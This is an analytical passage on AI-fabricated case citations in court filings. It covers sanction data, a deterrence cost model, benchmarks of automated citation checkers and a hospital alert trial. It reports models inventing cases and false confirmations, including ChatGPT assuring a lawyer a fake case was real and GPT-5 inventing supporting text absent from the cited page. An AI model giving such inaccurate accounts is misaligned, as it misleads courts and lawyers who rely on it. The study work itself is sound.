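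In *Stern v. Molina*, a bankruptcy judge did not fine a pro se defendant who cited fake cases. Instead, the judge required the defendant to include with every later filing a sworn statement that they had verified each authority, and to keep a complete copy of each one. (Ropes & Gray's summary places this duty on the plaintiff, apparently by mistake.) In *Celli*, Cronan warned a plaintiff who had filed a stream of apparently AI-written motions that further frivolous motions would lead to a ban on using AI.

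This approach burdens only people who have shown that they are a risk. A past offence gives the court some of the information about individual risk that Shavell's regulator lacked. A requirement to meet before filing also works on pro se litigants who are too poor to fear a fine, because they still want the court to accept their next motion.

This kind of check starts only after someone has filed a document citing a fake case and been caught. Suppose 100 people each file one such document, courts catch half of them, and one in five would do it again. A perfect check on the later filings of those caught would prevent 10 of the 120 filings with fake cases.

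Any check imposed on an offending lawyer must also apply in every court where that lawyer files. If it applies only in one case, the lawyer can file in another court the next day without it. Courts would need a shared register of these lawyers, with a set date for removing each name. Otherwise, one careless brief could burden a lawyer for an entire career.

The New York conditions are also mostly certification requirements, so a person who has already filed false citations gets to vouch for the next ones. A ban on AI is hard to enforce, and it takes a useful tool away from people who have no lawyer. A better option could be for a clerk to check the citations in every filing from a listed person against a database before docketing it. There should be few enough of these filings that the clerk can check each flagged citation by hand and clear those that are real without sending the brief back.

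## Have sanctions reduced fabricated citations?

Some judges have concluded that light penalties do not work. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote in *HoosierVac* that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues, who quote the decision, also doubt that sanctions have made filers more careful, because the number of cases kept growing. But the Indiana court had little evidence, since by one later count American judges had written only 18 decisions about lawyers' AI fabrications in 2023 and 2024 combined. Most lawyers could therefore have heard of only a handful of penalties.

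### What the database counts

Most claims about whether sanctions work rely on Charlotin's database. He started it in April 2025, when he was teaching lawyers about AI and found hardly any data on hallucinations. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin told Robert that this was not very many, "all things considered".

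Each entry is a decision in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations by an opponent, but includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He does not try to track all fake citations, so the database misses any that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Other trackers use different criteria. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected British cases as well as confirmed ones.

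The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data and so has a commercial interest in the problem. On 12 October 2026 it counted 2,184 entries. Of these, 1,492 were American, with 885 involving pro se litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, made a separate count for Maryland's bar association in July. The two counts nearly agree on the number of entries involving lawyers in 2025, with 208 in Langham's and 207 in Vaquill's. That is the only full year for which both counted lawyers.

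| US entries by year of decision | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (Vaquill, to 12 October) | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 |
| Everyone (Langham, to 27 July) | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Everyone, with a monetary sanction (Langham) | – | – | 97 | 58 |

Many entries in the database record no penalty. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries (27%), with a median of $3,000, including fee awards as well as fines. The database records a professional sanction in 116 entries (20%).

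The share with a penalty was lower still in two batches of recent entries, one from Charlotin's January 2026 list and one from his April list. In the 34 entries for American lawyers, courts had ordered five lawyers to pay something and another eight to explain why they should not face sanctions. Some of those eight probably had to pay later.

### Why the count cannot settle the question

The number of entries depends on how many people file AI-assisted documents, what share of those documents contain a fabrication, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge writes about it. Sanctions are supposed to reduce the share that contain a fabrication. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI, 10% contain a fake case, and courts discuss half of those, which produces 50 entries. The next year lawyers file 10,000 such briefs, only 2% contain a fake case, and courts discuss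 three quarters of those. The number of entries triples to 150, even though each brief is one-fifth as likely to contain a fake case.

AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure doesn't measure how many briefs they drafted with it, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text.

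Detection has probably improved too. Lawyers now know to look for fake cases, and courts have begun to criticise those who miss them in an opponent's brief. According to the ABA Journal, a lawyer who misses them may not receive the relief they asked for. That gives lawyers a stronger reason to check the other side's citations.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) has a good reply to part of this. The database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months of 2025. If that growth came from better searching, the article asks, why did the search not turn up many cases from 2023 and 2024? Vaquill's count supports the point, since even by October 2026 the database held only 14 American lawyer entries from 2024. Charlotin's own searching therefore cannot explain much of the rise. But the reply doesn't cover detection by opponents and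 judges. If nobody noticed a fake case in 2023, no judge wrote a decision about it, and there is nothing for Charlotin to find now.

The count began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Part of this fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government reported that his database held 712 cases at the end of 2025. It now holds about 944 from before 2026, so he found roughly a quarter of them after the year ended. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Even if late discoveries raised that total by half, it would still be below the third quarter's, so some of the fall is probably real.

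Neither the earlier rise nor the later fall shows whether sanctions work. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's free models up to late 2025, but their experiment ended before the fall began. Judges may also have stopped writing about fake citations at length now that they see so many. A decision that dismisses one in a footnote may not qualify for the database.

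New entries for American lawyers, the group that sanctions should affect most, had not slowed by October. Langham counted 256 lawyer entries for 2026 by 27 July, or about 37 a month. Vaquill's total eleven weeks later was 105 higher, an increase of about 41 a month, though some of the additions will have been older decisions.

Langham's own figures show a fall in the rate of sanctions, although she describes an "ongoing crackdown". Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the American entries for 2025 and 9% of those for 2026. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. Lawyers made up about the same share of entries in both years, so a shift towards pro se litigants does not explain the drop. Unfinished cases explain some of it, because a judge usually orders an explanation weeks or months before imposing a penalty. If the rest of the drop is real, the average offender faced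 a smaller risk of punishment in 2026 than in 2025. The growth in cases would then be poor evidence that heavy sanctions fail, because most offenders didn't receive one.

### A study that could answer it

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by checking briefs instead of counting decisions. They would run the same citation checker on a random sample of briefs from many courts and have a person confirm each suspected fake. They could then estimate the share of briefs that contain a fabrication, whether or not anyone complained. The sample should include briefs from before ChatGPT, because human errors would otherwise look like AI errors. Liu and colleagues' checking software found several citation errors in briefs filed before such models existed.

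The next step is to compare courts that changed their penalties or rules at different times. Suppose fabrications fell from 2% of briefs to 1% in a district after its judges began to impose heavy sanctions, and from 2% to 1.6% over the same period in districts whose penalties and rules stayed the same. The estimated effect of the sanctions would be a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. This comparison removes the influence of better models and wider AI use, as long as they affect both groups about equally.

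A court might have become stricter because it had just had a run of fake citations, which would probably have ended anyway. Comparing judges within the same court would help address this problem. Federal trial courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so a judge with a strict standing order should get much the same mix of lawyers as a colleague without one. Because lawyers know which judge they have when they write most of their briefs, any difference in fabrication rates would be good evidence that the order matters.

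If 1% of briefs contained a fabrication and a stricter policy halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each group of courts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same lawyers or judges appeared repeatedly. Even then, they would measure only the policy's local effect. Lawyers everywhere read about *Mata*, so comparing courts cannot reveal what would have happened without it.

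No published study appears to have measured whether sanctions have reduced fabricated citations. A proposal by Oliver Roberts, reported in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would produce a complete list of penalties, but the list would omit fabricated citations that nobody caught.

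### When checking pays

Without such a study, we can at least ask whether the penalties are large enough to make checking worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that an unchecked brief contains an error, $q$ the probability that somebody catches the error and a court penalises it, $S$ the penalty, and $c$ the cost of checking. If checking removes all errors, it pays when

$$p\,q\,S > c$$

In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1, $p$ is about 74% if each citation has an independent 6.57% chance of being fabricated. If checking costs $900, or $45 per citation, and the penalty is $3,000, an unchecked brief has an expected sanction of about $2,230 multiplied by $q$, so checking saves money only if $q$ is above 40%. With a $50,000 penalty, the threshold falls to 2.4%. If errors cluster, so that only half as many briefs contain one, both thresholds double.

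Lawyers probably face less than a 40% chance of a financial penalty. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 27% of lawyer entries, so even if every fabrication led to a decision, $q$ would be about 27%. Checking would then be worth its cost only if the average penalty exceeded $4,500. If half of fabrications led to a decision, the average would need to exceed $9,000. The average is probably well above the $3,000 median, because Langham counted six monetary sanctions above $50,000 in 2025 and 2026.

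Some lawyers may also expect to pay less than the full reported amount. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error were much less likely to face serious consequences, which lowers $S$ for a lawyer who plans to confess if caught. A court order also does not guarantee payment. According to Law360, the lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 in New York had given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

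How courts calculate the penalty also affects how much checking it encourages. Suppose $q$ is 50% and the penalty is $3,000 per brief, however many fakes it contains. Checking all 20 citations costs $900 and saves about $1,115 in expected sanctions. Checking only ten costs $450 and saves about $375, because a single fake among the other ten can still bring the full penalty. A flat penalty thus gives lawyers a reason to check everything or nothing. A penalty for each fake makes every check worth the same amount, but the $500 per fake case that the Oregon judge used in *Couvrette* would be too low here. Even if every fake were penalized, each check would save an expected $33 (6.57% of $500), less than the $45 it costs, so the penalty would have to be at least $685 per fake.

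Better models weaken the incentive to check. At 1.23%, the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues found, $p$ is only 22%, so even a $3,000 penalty that was certain to follow an error would not justify $900 of checking. Total errors could still fall, but the remaining ones would be more likely to reach the court unchecked.

Suspension and lost reputation add to the financial penalty. Suppose one penalised lawyer in twenty loses $100,000 of income through a suspension, and each penalised lawyer also loses $12,000 of business from clients who read about the case. These invented figures would raise the total expected loss from $3,000 to $20,000, and the 40% threshold would fall to about 6%. In Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, the chair of an American Bar Association committee on professional regulation says public discipline "follows a lawyer through their whole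 career", because most states never erase it. Even a lawyer who isn't fined can lose clients, because a critical opinion is public and Charlotin's database makes it easy to find.

The $900 figure is based on somebody opening and reading each case. The 6.57% rate covers only citations that do not exist or have the wrong case name, and a database lookup can find most of those in minutes. If a lookup took $20 of the lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty would justify it even if $q$ were only 1%. Penalties have therefore probably been large enough for some time to justify checking for fabricated citations, and lawyers who keep filing them are most likely misjudging $p$.

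### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime made the same assumption about offenders who are indifferent to risk. Under that assumption, a government could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more severely.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on criminal justice in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence for deterrence from a higher chance of being caught than from longer sentences. People often don't know the penalty, and they give little weight to something that might happen years later. They can also easily dismiss a small chance of a severe penalty as something that will happen to someone else.

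Most of that research concerns offences such as theft and drunk driving, which people commit knowingly. A lawyer who cites a fake case usually doesn't know that it is fake. But lawyers do choose whether to check their citations, and those who often skip the check without consequences will come to believe that skipping it is safe. Frequent detection would correct that belief, while a rare $100,000 award in another state might not. Severe penalties can also make punishment less certain, because a judge who thinks the standard penalty is too harsh may prefer to issue a warning.

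If the same holds for lawyers, courts would gain more from checking every filing for fake citations than from raising fines. The checks would catch nearly all of the invented cases that opponents now miss, so a modest penalty would be enough. In the earlier example, where checking costs $900, a penalty of about $1,200 would be enough if detection and punishment were certain.

### What lawyers say, and those who do it again

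Lawyers' explanations help to show which part of the calculation goes wrong. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, a federal magistrate judge in northern California said lawyers kept saying they didn't know AI could produce false information, which means they thought $p$ was close to zero. In court papers that Liu and colleagues collected, others say they had no time, which means $c$ was high. Langham adds that some blame subordinates or the AI tool.

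Lawyers offer these explanations when they hope for leniency, so judges should not take them at face value. Ignorance is the most convenient excuse because it suggests that the lawyer meant no harm, but it has become less believable with each year of publicity. But a lawyer can know that chatbots invent cases and still trust a specialised product. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal decision from October 2026 about filings whose author took legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A heavier fine for using ChatGPT carelessly would have little effect on someone who thinks the warning applies only to ChatGPT.

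People who offend again after a penalty are the clearest evidence against deterrence, because they knew the risk. The database contains some likely examples. A second entry for *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, from April 2026, records a $5,000 sanction for a lawyer and "additional" legal education, which suggests the court had already ordered some. In *Xiong v. Wofford*, a California federal court ordered a lawyer in January 2026 to tell the client and staff about two fabricated cases. In April, the same court demanded an explanation for three fabricated cases.

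It is hard to say how often lawyers repeat the error after a sanction. Four of the 89 American entries for lawyers and pro se litigants in the January and April batches carry a "(2)", which marks a second entry for the same case. Some of these may be later rulings on the same mistake, and the label misses lawyers who repeat the error in a different case. The database also cannot show how many lawyers became careful after a sanction, because those lawyers have no further entries. Researchers could find out by checking the citations in every brief that sanctioned lawyers filed in the two years before and after the penalty. They would need a comparison group of lawyers who had not been sanctioned, since many lawyers may have become more careful over the same period.

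### Litigants whom professional discipline cannot reach

Pro se litigants, who account for 59% of American entries in Vaquill's count, don't face suspension or damage to a professional reputation. They are also rarely fined. Of the 55 American pro se entries in the two batches, 30 record only a warning or admonishment, and four record an order to pay. If a first offence usually brings a warning, $S$ is close to zero, and the threat of a sanction won't by itself make checking worthwhile at any realistic chance of detection.

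Checking also costs self-represented litigants more than it costs lawyers, and Liu and colleagues add that these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), thinks it "no wonder" that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools.

More people are also representing themselves in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. The average number of these cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423. That increase would produce about 55% more fake citations from these plaintiffs even if each were as careful as before.

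Cohen-Sasson also tried to measure how many of these litigants use AI. He looked for features typical of AI writing in complaints about civil rights and certain federal statutes, and subtracted the share of older complaints that had the same features by chance. He estimated that AI helped to write 13.9% of the complaints that litigants drafted without a court form. This is the closest available substitute for the missing figure on AI use, but it covers only the complaint, which starts a case, and most legal citations come in later motions and briefs.

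The AI-like complaints came disproportionately from people who had not appeared in his sample before. Someone who goes to court once can't learn much from a penalty, and a person who has never filed a lawsuit is unlikely to have read about sanctions in other people's cases.

These litigants can lose the case itself. In April 2026 an Oregon appeals court dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to a decision of the state's utility commission because she had submitted fabricated citations. Dismissal is a far heavier penalty than $3,000 for someone with a strong claim. It is much lighter for someone whose claim would have failed anyway, and Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61% of the AI-like complaints, compared with 54% of the others.

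## How much do automated checks catch?

Checking every filing would make even modest penalties effective, but only if the check finds fake cases without blocking too many briefs that contain none. Liu and colleagues tested how often AI writes bad citations and how well AI can find them.

The drafting experiment used plausible prompts inferred from real filings that contained hallucinations. GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, compared with 1.23% for the best 2024 model, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.001$). Both rates are low estimates because real cases counted as correct even when they did not support the argument.

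The newer models also cited cases that were much more obscure. The median case in GPT-3.5's drafts had more than 500 citations in the legal literature, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases are more likely to be missing from free databases, so drafts from a model that finds better-tailored cases can be harder to check.

### A test with planted errors

To test automated checkers, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts are statements written by language models about what a court decided in a case. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. The set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error.

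They planted five kinds of error:

- For a non-existent case, they cited a series of reports that does not exist.
- For a mismatched name, they put one case's name on another's citation, turning *Cinel v. Connick* into *Boone v. Vinson*.
- For a wrong page, they chose an earlier page of the same opinion.
- For a misquotation, they replaced a word or two with synonyms.
- For a misrepresentation, they changed what the brief said the case had decided.

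Their best checker was an AI agent built on GPT-5. It lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marks each as pending. It then chooses an action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener (Free Law Project's database), opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web. After each action it updates the list, marking items as correct or hallucinated. It stops when it has finished or has taken 30 steps.

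One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real 2006 decision, by its Westlaw number. CourtListener had no match, so a simple lookup would have wrongly flagged the citation. The agent searched the web, found a document from another federal case that cited the decision, and correctly accepted it. But the same reasoning could lead the agent to accept a fake case that other documents have repeated, such as *Varghese*, which now appears in many court documents.

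Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, running the model Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentations caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pages caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall (all errors caught) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
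| Precision (flags that were right) | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the Claude Code percentages seem to come from a slightly earlier version of the test. In that version, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that the GPT-5 agent had 82.8% recall and 47.6% precision, and that it caught 97.1% of mismatched names but only 18.2% of wrong pages. Weighted by the number of errors of each kind, the May rates imply a recall of about 78%, well below the reported 82.8%. The revised rates are probably more reliable, because they imply a recall of about 85%, close to the reported 84.4%.

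The precision figures mean that the GPT-5 agent raised about one false flag per excerpt, although a typical excerpt has only two citations. Claude Code raised about one for every six excerpts. Precision would be lower on ordinary filings, because they contain a smaller share of wrong citations than the test, where about a quarter are wrong. The agent's unexpected flags also included more than ten real errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

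The perfect score on non-existent cases may also overstate the agent's ability. A citation to a series of reports that does not exist is easy to spot as fake, but chatbots usually invent a page in a real series, as ChatGPT did for *Varghese*. Some evidence suggests that checkers can catch these too. In a test described in LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a commercial checker found all the fake cases in *Mata* in about 50 seconds. For some it found no such citation, and for others the name did not match.

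### Missing pages

Wrong page references are hard to catch partly because free databases often lack the page numbers from commercial publishers' printed volumes. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In one excerpt, the GPT-5 agent confirmed two quotations from the Supreme Court decision *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but after 28 steps it still could not confirm the page because its copy of the opinion had no page markers.

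Searches like this also use up steps that the agent needs for other citations. The agent reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, which caused it to miss more than a third of the errors that it failed to catch. It often repeated a failed lookup instead of moving on. Whole briefs would be harder to check, since the longest that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations.

In a blog post about the May results, Liu and colleagues blamed the agent's poor performance on page references entirely on missing information rather than the model's ability. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested that ability directly by giving models the text of the cited page. He used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. In some, he substituted an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or just a different page of the right case. These are the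 results on court opinions for five of the 14 model configurations he tested.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
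| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

Better data would not solve the whole problem, because GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages even when it was given the page to read. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, but it also flagged a third of the genuine citations. Some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance, and legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

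The models tended to accept any page on the right topic. One citation attributed a quotation about reading statements "in context" to a page that described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. It invented support like this for about two-thirds of the errors it missed.

Verma then told the models to check that quoted words were on the page and not to accept a citation just because it was on topic. GPT-5 now caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, but it also flagged 16.9% of genuine citations. He concludes that the instruction made models flag more citations overall without making them better at telling wrong pages from genuine citations. That conclusion doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which with the instruction caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the genuine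 citations.

Ordinary text search could help a lot. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page number and the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A search for the exact words would have caught those errors, though it would have to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers legitimately use in quotations.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

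Citing the wrong page of the right case usually wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but the error is much more serious if nothing in the opinion supports the claim. Anyone who looks up a fake case will discover that it doesn't exist, whereas a busy judge who looks up a misdescribed real case will find a genuine opinion on the right subject. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresentation the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case, and UNC Law Library calls misstatements of real cases "trickier" than fake ones. They are also common, as *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point.

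Models do better when they can read the whole opinion. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used recent decisions of New York's highest court to create 3,396 short claims about what a decision said. Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and some were neither supported nor contradicted by it. The best models classified up to 97% correctly. For these models, missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and the hardest claims were those that linked the decision to a plausible precedent it never mentioned.

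A language model wrote these claims, and a clear contradiction, such as "reversed" for "affirmed", is easier to judge than a lawyer's stretched reading of an old case. Even a checker with 97% accuracy has a 46% chance of misjudging at least one of 20 citations, if its errors are independent.

Models are a much worse source of case citations when they can't search a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to name the cases that a court had relied on, without letting them search. None scored above 7 out of 100. When they failed, all but one named specific cases more than 94% of the time instead of admitting doubt. Telling three smaller models not to guess made two of them decline more often, but almost none of their answers were correct.

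The same 21 models scored between 41 and 96 when they had to check a citation instead of producing one. Mistral-7B, a small model, got the best score on one of the checking tasks, ahead of every commercial model, so that score may partly reflect a tendency to give the same answer each time. A lawyer should not treat a chatbot's assurance that a case is real as a check. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it told him the case was real.

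*Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models decline to answer when none of the options is right. Each of its 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion and asked what the cited case had decided. The correct answer was missing from 1,670 of them, so the model should have chosen "none of these". The six chatbot-style models picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong answer in 30%, but it also rejected the correct answer in 26% of the questions that had one.

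Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong answer in 18.4% of questions. When the system accepted its answer only if a second model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%. This also made more work for people, because the share of questions sent for review even though the right answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost, so the main expense is the reviewers' time.

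Those tests, from October 2026, used cheaper models, and the other benchmarks used models from mid-2026 or earlier. The strongest current models would probably do better, especially at reading opinions. But better reading will not help if the opinion or the page number is missing from the database.

### False alarms on honest briefs

Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of them (24% in the May version), Claude Code about 11%, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. If a brief has $n$ such citations and the checker flags each with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag is

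$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For a brief with four of them, that is 68% with the GPT-5 agent (67% at the May rate), 37% with Claude Code and 99% with Gemini. A hard gate using the GPT-5 agent would therefore stop most such briefs even if all their citations were real.

Four unmatched citations are not unusual for an appeal. Liu and colleagues collected 323 briefs with 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten, or almost nine per brief. With nine unmatched citations, the chance of at least one false flag is 92% for the GPT-5 agent and 65% for Claude Code. In practice, false flags probably cluster in briefs that cite many unpublished decisions, so fewer briefs would be affected, but each would have more flags.

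How far a court can trust a flag depends on how often the filer cites fake cases. Suppose the database is missing one genuine citation in ten, and the agent wrongly flags a quarter of those but makes no other mistakes. It will then flag about 2.5% of genuine citations. If 6.57% of citations are fake, as in GPT-5.1's drafts, about 74% of the flags will be right. That share falls to a third at the 1.23% rate, and to 4% if careful lawyers cite only one fake case in every thousand citations.

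### Warnings, clerks and better databases

Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs, each with 20 citations, and 50 of the briefs contain a fake case. Each of the other 950 cites two genuine cases missing from the database. A simple lookup would wrongly flag all 950, while the GPT-5 agent would wrongly flag about 416.

With a soft gate, those 416 lawyers would get a warning but could still file. Most could dismiss it quickly because they would have the case open or know where they had found it. A litigant without a database subscription might struggle, since Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. The false warnings are a larger problem. Even if the agent caught all 50 fakes, only about one in nine flagged briefs would contain one. A lawyer who has seen several false warnings might reasonably ignore the next, even though it could be about a fake case.

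Letting filers appeal to a clerk would stop them from ignoring a correct flag. In this example, the agent would raise 475 false flags per 1,000 briefs. If a clerk with access to Westlaw needed ten minutes for each, clearing them would take about 79 hours. It would take about 35 hours at Claude Code's false-flag rate and 317 with a simple lookup. A court could spare 35 hours more easily than 317, so the accuracy of the checker largely determines whether a right of appeal is practical.

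A complete case database would prevent most of these false flags. Canada is closer to having one than the United States is. Liu and colleagues cite an Ontario tribunal that said checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", whose coverage is generally complete for decisions after 2001. But an AI tool with access to a complete database may still misread the cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which own the main commercial databases, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

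American courts could prevent some false flags without buying every opinion by requiring a docket number alongside any Westlaw or Lexis number. Many of the citations that CourtListener could not match use these commercial numbers, and its database may contain the decision but not the commercial number. Claude Code raised fewer false flags because it searched for the opinion itself. A docket number would give the software something to search for, but the software still could not confirm that the commercial number was right.

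Until databases improve, blocking a filing is easiest to justify when the software has found evidence of an error. If a citation leads to a different case, as the *Petersen* citation did in *Mata*, the filer has something to correct, even if it is only a typing error. The software should tolerate small misspellings, so that it doesn't block a filing for citing *Plyler v. Doe* as *Plyer v. Doe*. If the software finds no matching case, a warning or a clerk's review is better, because a missing record is weak evidence that a case is fake.

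### Do people check less when software checks for them?

Verma warns that missed errors create "false reassurance". The invented explanations he found make this worse, because a lawyer who reads that a page "expressly states" the point may see no need to open the page.

Experiments in other settings suggest the concern is realistic. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when the instruments showed that the advice was wrong. Lawyers have more time than someone flying a simulator and face penalties for mistakes, so the effect could be smaller for them.

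Even a lookup that catches every fake case could do harm if it led lawyers to read much less. Suppose a set of AI-drafted briefs contains 30 fake cases and 40 misdescribed real ones, and lawyers catch half of each by reading. Then 35 errors reach the court. With the lookup, only misdescribed cases can get through, so the total rises above 35 only if lawyers catch fewer than one in eight of them. If a misdescribed case does twice as much harm as a fake one, total harm rises once lawyers catch fewer than about three in ten, so a drop from half to a quarter would make the lookup harmful.

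A court or law firm could measure the effect directly. It could give lawyers drafts with a few misdescribed cases planted in them, show a randomly chosen half a clean lookup report first, and compare how many errors each group found. It could also vary the report. Some lawyers might be told only that the brief had passed, and others that all 20 cases exist but that nobody had checked their contents. A third group could be shown the passage that each citation relies on, so that they had to compare it with the brief.

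## What other professions show

Hospitals have run the kind of experiment that courts lack. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about dangerous orders, and one group of researchers tested what happens when the warning is almost impossible to override. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on consultants or scientists, but some of them, like some lawyers, pass on references that an AI system invented. The people who find those references and the penalties that follow differ between professions.

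### An alert that clinicians could barely dismiss

Warfarin thins the blood, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the researcher Brian Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that matter. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and his colleagues added what they called a "nearly hard stop" to the ordering software at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals. If a clinician ordered both drugs for one patient, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

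The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the new alert, a nearly hard stop, or to the hospitals' usual practice, which relied on pharmacists to intervene. Over about six months from August 2006, they wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these prescriptions triggered an alert. A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the new alert and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

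The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that leaving half of the clinicians with the usual practice would be unethical. Six months in, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two had waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, though none came to harm.

At the other group's rate, clinicians would have responded as desired to about 26 of the 194 alerts. The nearly hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, and it delayed treatment four times, or once for every 21 of those orders. If one in twenty of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled badly, the alert prevented about four serious bleeds, which probably outweighs four delays if the delays are short. The trial's main result concerns prescribing, though, so it doesn't show how many bleeds the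 alert prevented. The ten-minute limit may also exaggerate the difference, because a pharmacist who phones after 15 minutes can still get an order changed.

Under the usual practice, clinicians went ahead 86.5% of the time, even with an interaction this dangerous. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US health agency, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they think unimportant. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) adds that too many alerts could lead doctors to override the important ones too. But an override isn't always a mistake. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals receive both drugs, and some of them, such as certain HIV patients, have good reason to.

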